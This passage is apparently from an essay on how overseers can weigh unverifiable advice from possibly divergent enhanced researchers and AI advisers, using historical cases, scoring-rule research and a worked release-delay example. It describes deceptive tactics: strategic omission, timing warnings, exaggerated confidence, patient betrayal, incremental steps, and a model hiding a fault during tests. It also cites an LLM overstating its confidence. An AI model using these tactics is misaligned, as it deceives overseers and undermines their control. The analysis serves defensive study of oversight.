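Overseers can sometimes protect themselves by being suspicious of omissions. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if a seller can prove what he knows, and buyers know how much he knows, they should assume the worst about anything he leaves out. In the example, overseers who knew there were ten facts could assume that all five missing ones were worrying. They would then put the chance of safety at only 20%, and the adviser would do better by reporting everything. But this works only if overseers know there are ten facts, and an enhanced researcher may know of considerations that have never occurred to the overseers.

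An adviser can also choose when to speak. A researcher who notices a flaw in a safety test in March could report it while there is time to run a better one, or wait until two days before the release. The later warning is just as true, but by then the overseers can rely only on the researcher's advice about what to do. An adviser can therefore deliberately create the effect of urgency that Aghion and Tirole described. An adviser who wants existing plans to go ahead could also recommend an excellent study that will take two years when the decision is due in one.

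Honest people do all of these things without meaning to. Someone convinced that a model is safe will remember reassuring results more easily, spend less time thinking of alternatives and see no urgency in mentioning a small doubt. The overseers would receive the same misleading report from this person as from someone trying to deceive them.

### John von Neumann and preventive war

Yudkowsky and Soares use von Neumann as one of their standards of human intelligence, and he also gave strategic advice. He helped found game theory, worked on the first atomic bombs and later advised the US government on nuclear weapons. He supported preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. According to his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, he said in 1950 that if people proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. In 1951 he wrote to Lewis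 Strauss, a former member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that the US-Soviet conflict would very probably end in total war.

American officials could check part of his reasoning. They knew their own arsenal had about 300 weapons in 1950, and they had detected the first Soviet test in 1949. The Soviet Union probably had about five weapons, so the United States had a large lead that was likely to shrink. But the case for attacking relied on the claim that a later war was nearly inevitable, which nobody could check.

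The war never happened, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. This is strong evidence against a very high risk of war but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. If the risk of nuclear war had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1950 to 1991 would have been about 1%. At 2% a year, it would have been 44%. Von Neumann was probably far too confident, but people can reasonably disagree about how lucky the world was.

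His advice may also have reflected his values. He grew up in Budapest, and his family left Hungary for a time during the communist government of 1919. He told a Senate committee in 1955 that he had been violently opposed to Marxism for as long as he could remember. That hostility could have led him to overestimate the chance of war, or to care less about the Soviet citizens an attack would kill.

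The government can't tell from the recommendation alone which of these explanations is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack in 1950 would have killed 10 million people on the Soviet side and 1 million on the American side, while a later war would have killed 50 million on each. An adviser who wanted to minimise deaths and counted every life equally would recommend attacking if the chance of a later war was above 11%. One who counted only American and allied lives would recommend it if the chance was above 2%. Both would favour an attack if they put the chance at 20%, so the government could not tell from their advice that they had different values.

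Asking the advisers separately about the chance of war and the value of Soviet lives would help if they answered honestly. But an adviser's hopes and fears can affect an estimate too. People with different starting points also reached similar conclusions. In the late 1940s, for example, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons.

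### Frederick Lindemann and the bombing of Germany

The physicist Frederick Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell, was Winston Churchill's closest scientific adviser during the Second World War. On 30 March 1942 he sent Churchill a short paper about bombing German cities. The air force had received orders in February to attack residential areas, but other services wanted some of its bombers, and Lindemann's paper defended the policy with a simple numerical argument.

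Lindemann calculated that each new bomber would drop about 40 tons of bombs before the Germans shot it down, and that each ton would make 100 to 200 people homeless if it fell on a built-up area. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs hit built-up areas, those 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Germany's 58 largest towns had about 22 million inhabitants. Lindemann concluded that the bombing could drive most of them from their homes, and that there was little doubt this would break the people's spirit.

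Henry Tizard, a chemist who had led the committee that backed the development of radar, checked the figures within weeks. He thought Britain would have about 7,000 bombers and that only about a quarter of the bombs would hit their targets. These two changes alone reduce the 200,000 tons to 70,000. The physicist Patrick Blackett found another error. Lindemann had included all the bombs that every bomber delivered by the middle of 1943 would ever drop, although many of those bombers would have only just entered service by then.

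Lindemann's claim about morale was also open to question at the time. He relied on studies of German raids on Hull and Birmingham. The final report on those towns, which Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal completed in early April, found no evidence of panic in either. But it was harder to predict how Germans would respond to much heavier bombing, and nobody could have settled that without carrying out the bombing.

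The writer and scientist C. P. Snow made the dispute famous in his 1960 Harvard lectures, published as *Science and Government*. He said Tizard had found Lindemann's estimate of the destruction five times too high, Blackett had found it six times too high, and the postwar survey showed it was ten times too high. Snow used the case to warn against giving one scientist unchallenged influence over a head of government. He openly sided with Tizard, and his account emphasises Lindemann's dislike of Tizard, with whom Lindemann had quarrelled bitterly over air defence in the 1930s.

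According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, Allied bombing had made about 7.5 million Germans homeless by the end of the war. Lindemann had forecast far more for 1943, from a much smaller air campaign. German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944, and civilian morale suffered, but not enough to end the war. It is harder to say whether the bombing was a mistake. Some historians argue that it held back German production and kept fighters and anti-aircraft guns away from the front.

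Lindemann's main errors all made bombing look more effective. If four errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all four would favour bombing would be one in sixteen. So his paper was probably biased, but the bias may not have been deliberate, because an honest enthusiast's errors aren't independent either. He may have believed in bombing and failed to question convenient figures, or he may have wanted the policy for other reasons, such as hatred of the Nazis, and chosen figures that would persuade Churchill.

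Lindemann was probably not just trying to promote bombers, since in 1941 he had asked for an investigation of bombing accuracy. It found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. In 1942 he still assumed that half the bombs would hit built-up areas, partly because he expected better equipment.

Tizard told Lindemann that he had no fundamental objection to the bombing policy, but he doubted that it could be decisive on the scale Britain could manage by 1943, and he worried about taking aircraft away from the war at sea. Lindemann replied that the damage would be very great even if his figures were not exact. Tizard could correct the arithmetic without knowing why Lindemann had got it wrong, but the correction did not change the government's policy.

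## Ways to use advice that cannot be verified

Tizard checked the figures he could in Lindemann's paper and formed his own view of the rest. Overseers could treat an enhanced researcher's advice the same way, and they have several other options between refusing it and obeying it. The options differ in how much time they take and how a divergent adviser could defeat them.

### Checking reasons and short-term predictions

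Overseers can ask an adviser to break a recommendation into the claims that support it. An adviser who recommends closing a research programme might say that its methods stopped improving a year ago, that they fail on larger models, and that no likely discovery would fix them. Overseers could check the first claim in an afternoon and the second in a few weeks. They would still have to take the third on trust, but they would know how much of the case depended on it.

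People who cannot verify advice can also ask the adviser for predictions about the next few days or weeks and score them, but some ways of scoring reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who expects sun with 70% probability, cloud with 20% and rain with 10%. Her score is the probability she gave to whatever weather occurs. If she is honest, she can expect a score of 0.54 (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), but if she claims to be certain of sun, she can expect 0.70.

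Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. One such rule is the squared error that Tetlock and his colleagues used, where lower scores are better. Suppose an adviser thinks a model has a 70% chance of failing a test next week. Saying 70% gives a score of 0.09 if the model fails and 0.49 if it passes, for an expected score of 0.21. Saying 90% gives 0.01 if it fails and 0.81 if it passes, for an expected score of 0.25. In general, misstating a belief by x adds x² to the expected score.

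Penalizing an adviser for the squared error of its forecasts gives it little reason to be honest if it also cares what the overseers decide. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely enough, and a forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. Similarly, suppose overseers will release a model if their adviser puts the chance of serious failure below 5%. An adviser that believes the chance is 8% but wants the release can say 4.9%, which adds only about 0.001 to its expected penalty.

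Boutilier shows that a decision-maker can restore an expert's incentive to be honest by making payments that offset the expert's interest in the decision. To design these payments, the decision-maker has to know how much each decision is worth to the expert. If they know this only partially, they can only limit how far the expert will misreport. Overseers are unlikely to know how much a particular future is worth to an enhanced researcher, and they could hardly afford to offset it.

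Scoring can also reward dishonesty from an adviser who has no stake in the decision. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that ordinary scoring fails if people always follow the advice and observe only the result of the option they choose. Suppose research programme A has a 60% chance of success and programme B has 10%. If the adviser is honest, the overseers fund A and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.24. If the adviser falsely gives A a 5% chance, the overseers fund B and never test the claim about A. B's failure is easy to predict, so the adviser's expected penalty is only 0.09.

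One remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen at random, which might be acceptable for small research projects but would be reckless for releases. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes scoring several advisers against one another. A rival who gave A its true 60% would get A funded, and the adviser who had said 5% would then score much worse on A. This works only if the advisers really compete. The simplest remedy is to score predictions about things that overseers will observe whatever they decide, such as the result of a test already under way.

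### What a good record leaves open

Advisers may also exaggerate because they want people to rely on them. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI agent that knows whether it is likely to succeed at a task, tells a user how confident it is, and earns a fee if the user gives it the task. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. A user who believed every report would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without losing its reputation for honesty.

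Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and its true chances of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. They calculate that this behaviour would eliminate 68% of what a user gains from delegating. Even a user who understood the behaviour perfectly could recover less than a third of the loss, because the reports no longer contain the information the user needs.

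A long track record exposes an incompetent adviser much more reliably than one who is waiting for the right moment to mislead. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who earn trust by providing accurate and valuable information, and describes when they benefit from exploiting that trust. Suppose overseers think their adviser has a 20% chance of being divergent, and that a divergent adviser is equally likely to mislead them at once or to give good advice until the most important decision. A long run of good advice rules out an adviser who would mislead them at once, which lowers the chance of divergence to 11%. More good advice can't lower it further, because a patient divergent adviser has the same record as an honest one until that decision.

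Overseers could start new advisers on small decisions. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that stakes should rise over time when the person receiving advice may be strongly biased, because that person then behaves well to protect larger benefits later. The same incentive would probably restrain a biased adviser as long as larger decisions were still to come. But it would not restrain the adviser on the largest decision, which may be whether to launch a superintelligence.

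### Judging an expert whose work one cannot follow

Overseers may have no useful track record to judge an adviser by. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their past successes.

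A layperson who can't follow the arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. This sign would be a poor basis for choosing between an enhanced researcher and an ordinary critic, because the researcher would probably win the exchange even when the critic was right.

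Evidence about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Overseers can similarly find out who employs an adviser and which companies the adviser owns shares in, but they can't look up how the adviser hopes AI will change the world.

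Goldman thinks past successes may be a layperson's best evidence of which experts to trust. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. A recommendation to pause AI development can't be checked this way, because if governments pause and no disaster follows, they won't know whether the pause prevented one. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions more generally whether laypeople will reliably reach a better justified view by judging the experts instead of the question.

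People may also weigh the evidence badly once they know the expert's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw answers from GPT-4, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received the model's suggestions on what to look up.

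GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Their research generally raised their confidence in both the model's right and wrong answers, though by less for the wrong ones. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods, so better ones, such as debates over several rounds, might still help.

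These results are also a problem for a rule that overseers may act only on advice they can verify, because people who think they are verifying an expert's work may mostly be deferring to it. Overseers could have a separate team study the question before anyone hears the recommendation. That takes as long as an ordinary assessment, perhaps a week or two for a release. An adviser could still influence the team by choosing which documents it sees, so the overseers should choose them.

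### Asking several advisers separately

If several enhanced researchers are available, overseers can give them the same documents and have them write their answers before talking to one another. This takes little longer than asking one adviser. If one researcher says a test is flawed and another says the flaw is harmless, overseers know which question to investigate.

Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement counts as extra evidence only if that expert was more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. A guru's followers, who would agree either way, add nothing to the guru's opinion, however many they are. But a second expert who has heard the first expert's reasons, looked for flaws in them and remained free to reject them still adds some evidence.

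Suppose each of three advisers has a 20% chance of being divergent, and overseers will release a model only if all three recommend it. The chance that all three are divergent is 0.8% if their values are independent, but 20% if one selection process gave them all the same motive. Twenty people who volunteered for enhancement because they thought AI companies were reckless might all recommend long pauses without coordinating.

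Overseers could look for advisers from different countries and programmes, and include unenhanced experts with different views, to reduce the risk that the advisers share an upbringing or motive. The unenhanced experts would make the group more independent but would lack the better judgment that was the reason for asking enhanced researchers.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes a similar arrangement for AI advisers. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions and ask this "parliament of advisors" whether to deploy a model. They could first test the agents by withholding everything written after 2020 and checking whether the agents made superhuman forecasts and rediscovered major research results. Human advisers can't be tested this way because they have already lived through those years. The proposal acknowledges that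 the plan fails if the agents are badly misaligned to begin with.

### Acting only where overseers can undo the step

One option is for overseers to act on unverified advice only when they can reverse the step it recommends. They would need almost no time beforehand, so this option is attractive when a decision is urgent. But few steps are completely reversible.

| Recommended step | What overseers can undo | What they can't undo |
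|---|---|---|
| Pause training for three months | They can restart training | Rivals' progress, and any loss of political support for another pause |
| Release a model on the company's own servers | They can switch it off | Harm that people have already done with it |
| Publish the model's files | Almost nothing | Copies that other people have made |
| Move a team to new research | They can move the team back | Lost months and the departure of staff who disagreed |

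The rule clearly excludes publishing a model's files on an adviser's word. It probably allows a change of research direction, unless that would close the only team of its kind. The other two cases depend on what people think would happen otherwise. Irving sees a slowdown as the careful choice, while Karnofsky worries that a company pausing alone would mainly give competitors a chance to catch up.

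People can disagree about releases in the same way. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. One overseer wants to hold it back because criminals could use it, and another wants to release it because criminals will have a similar model next month and companies need time to fix the flaws. Each thinks the other is taking an irreversible risk. A rule to be cautious won't settle this, so they should estimate what it would take to recover from each option, including doing nothing. If neither mistake is recoverable, this comparison won't settle it either.

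A divergent adviser could defeat the rule with a series of small steps. Suppose an adviser recommends moving 5% of a programme's remaining staff to other work each month. Overseers could easily reverse any one move, but after a year the programme would have lost almost half its people, perhaps including those best able to rebuild it. Overseers should therefore also limit the total change they accept without checking.

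### Following advice for a fixed term

Overseers can also adopt a recommendation for a fixed term, after which it lapses unless they renew it. If bad advice does more harm the longer people follow it, a short term limits the damage. In the original break-even example, a divergent adviser could do extra harm equal to three wrong decisions, so advice was worth following only if the chance that the adviser was divergent was below about 6%. If a fixed term reduced that extra harm to 0.6 of a wrong decision, the limit would rise to 18%.

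If overseers act on unverified advice for a fixed term, that term has to be long enough for useful evidence to arrive. If they pause training for three months to wait for a study that takes a year, they will face the same question at the review with little new evidence. A fixed term also does little to limit the harm from an irreversible step.

Overseers can fall into the habit of renewing a pause. If they have an 80% chance of renewing a three-month pause at each review, the pause has a 51% chance of lasting a full year. An adviser who wants a long pause could ask for a short one and find a new reason to extend it each time. To prevent this, overseers can write down at the start what they would expect to see by the review date if the advice was right. This resembles an if-then commitment, except that overseers act first and then use the evidence to decide whether to continue. Someone other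 than the adviser should then argue for or against renewal.

### Does better judgment give an adviser authority?

If an adviser passes all these checks and clearly has better judgment than the overseers, there is a respectable argument that the overseers should simply do what the adviser says. In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's, and defends the service conception, on which authority has to serve the people under it. *The Service Conception* describes one of its conditions, the "normal justification thesis", which requires that people conform better to the reasons that already apply to them if they let the authority's commands guide them than if they don't.

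Raz also thinks that an authority's commands should replace people's own judgment instead of being weighed alongside it. This makes some sense. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, the overseers are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the overseers always follow the adviser, they will be right 80% of the time. If they overrule the adviser in half of their disagreements, chosen roughly at random, they will be right only 70% of the time. They can beat 80% only if they can tell when their own judgment is unusually good.

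In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) denies that authority follows from expertise. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones. But he calls the conclusion that those people should rule the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to a government of experts.

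Estlund argues that an expert's claim to rule must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people may doubt that someone is an expert. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jury's verdict has moral force even when it is mistaken, because the procedure tends to reach correct verdicts and people can accept that procedure without agreeing on who the wisest judge is.

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reaches a similar conclusion without requiring everyone to accept the expert. If we obey experts to make up for our own poor judgment, we have to be able to identify them more reliably than we can judge the original question. He doubts that citizens can usually do this in politics. Overseers who can't tell a good alignment plan from a bad one may also be unable to tell which of the people writing the plans are experts.

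Raz's argument works best when the decision belongs to the overseers. The head of a laboratory could reasonably follow a better judge on which experiments to fund. But launching a superintelligence would endanger billions of people who had no say in choosing the adviser, and the adviser's intelligence does not make up for that. Estlund's objection also applies to overseers, because a company's board doesn't gain the right to take that risk by relying on its own opinion instead of an enhanced researcher's.

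Governments can still use expert advice. Viehoff distinguishes obeying people because they are experts from considering expertise when choosing officials. A government could appoint an enhanced researcher to a safety agency with limited powers, and dismiss the researcher like any other official.

### A three-month delay with two weeks to decide

Suppose a company plans to release a model on its own servers on 15 June. On 1 June an enhanced researcher recommends waiting three months because the model may have a serious fault that it hides when it recognises a test. The researcher can't prove this, and a full investigation would take the whole three months. If the company acted only on advice it could verify, it would release the model on schedule.

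At the overseers' request, a team that hasn't heard the recommendation first estimates a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. After considering the researcher's opinion, the overseers raise their own estimate to 20%.

They then compare the harms. Suppose a three-month delay does 1 unit of harm and releasing a faulty model does 20. If there is a fault, the investigation has a 50% chance of finding it in time for the company to fix it, so the delay would prevent 10 units of harm on average. The delay is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 10%. The team's estimate is exactly 10% and the overseers' is well above it, so the advice matters to the decision about whether to delay.

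Next, the overseers ask the researcher for a prediction they can check within ten days. The researcher suggests suppressing the model's ability to recognise tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researcher says a model with the fault would then have an 80% chance of misbehaving in more than 5% of the transcripts. The team estimates that a model without the fault would have a 30% chance of doing so.

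If the model does misbehave that often, the overseers' estimate of a fault rises from 20% to 40%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 7%, and they should release the model on time. A divergent researcher could choose a result that would probably occur even without the fault. If 70% of models without the fault misbehaved this often, the result would raise the estimate only to 22%. The team should therefore work out independently what share of models without the fault misbehave this often, ideally by trying the procedure on older models.

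Meanwhile, the overseers separately ask two other enhanced researchers. One agrees with the delay. The other thinks six weeks of tests would provide most of the evidence. Both trained with the first researcher, so the agreement is weak evidence, but the suggestion of six weeks is useful. Crawford and Sobel's theory is another reason not to take the figure of three months too literally.

On 12 June, the test results show that the model misbehaved in 7% of the transcripts. The company's board, which was already responsible for the release, postpones it by six weeks, to 27 July. The board announces that it will release the model then unless the same behaviour appears in tests of the unaltered model, or the separate team still puts the chance of a fault above 10%. If the researcher was only trying to slow the company down, the deception has delayed the release by six weeks.

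The answer could change if a competitor was about to release a less careful model. If that raised the harm from a three-month delay to 5 units, the chance of a fault would have to be above 50% to justify the delay. At 40%, the overseers should reject it, though a shorter delay or a release to a few closely monitored customers might still make sense.

The overseers should also be much more suspicious of the opposite advice. If the team had found signs of a fault and the researcher had urged an immediate release, a review date could not have undone the harm from a bad decision. A researcher who wanted the release could also have noticed the fault and said nothing. The overseers would then have had only the team's 10% estimate and no reason to run the extra test. They can make silence riskier for advisers by asking each of them, before every release, to write down the most serious problem they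 know of.
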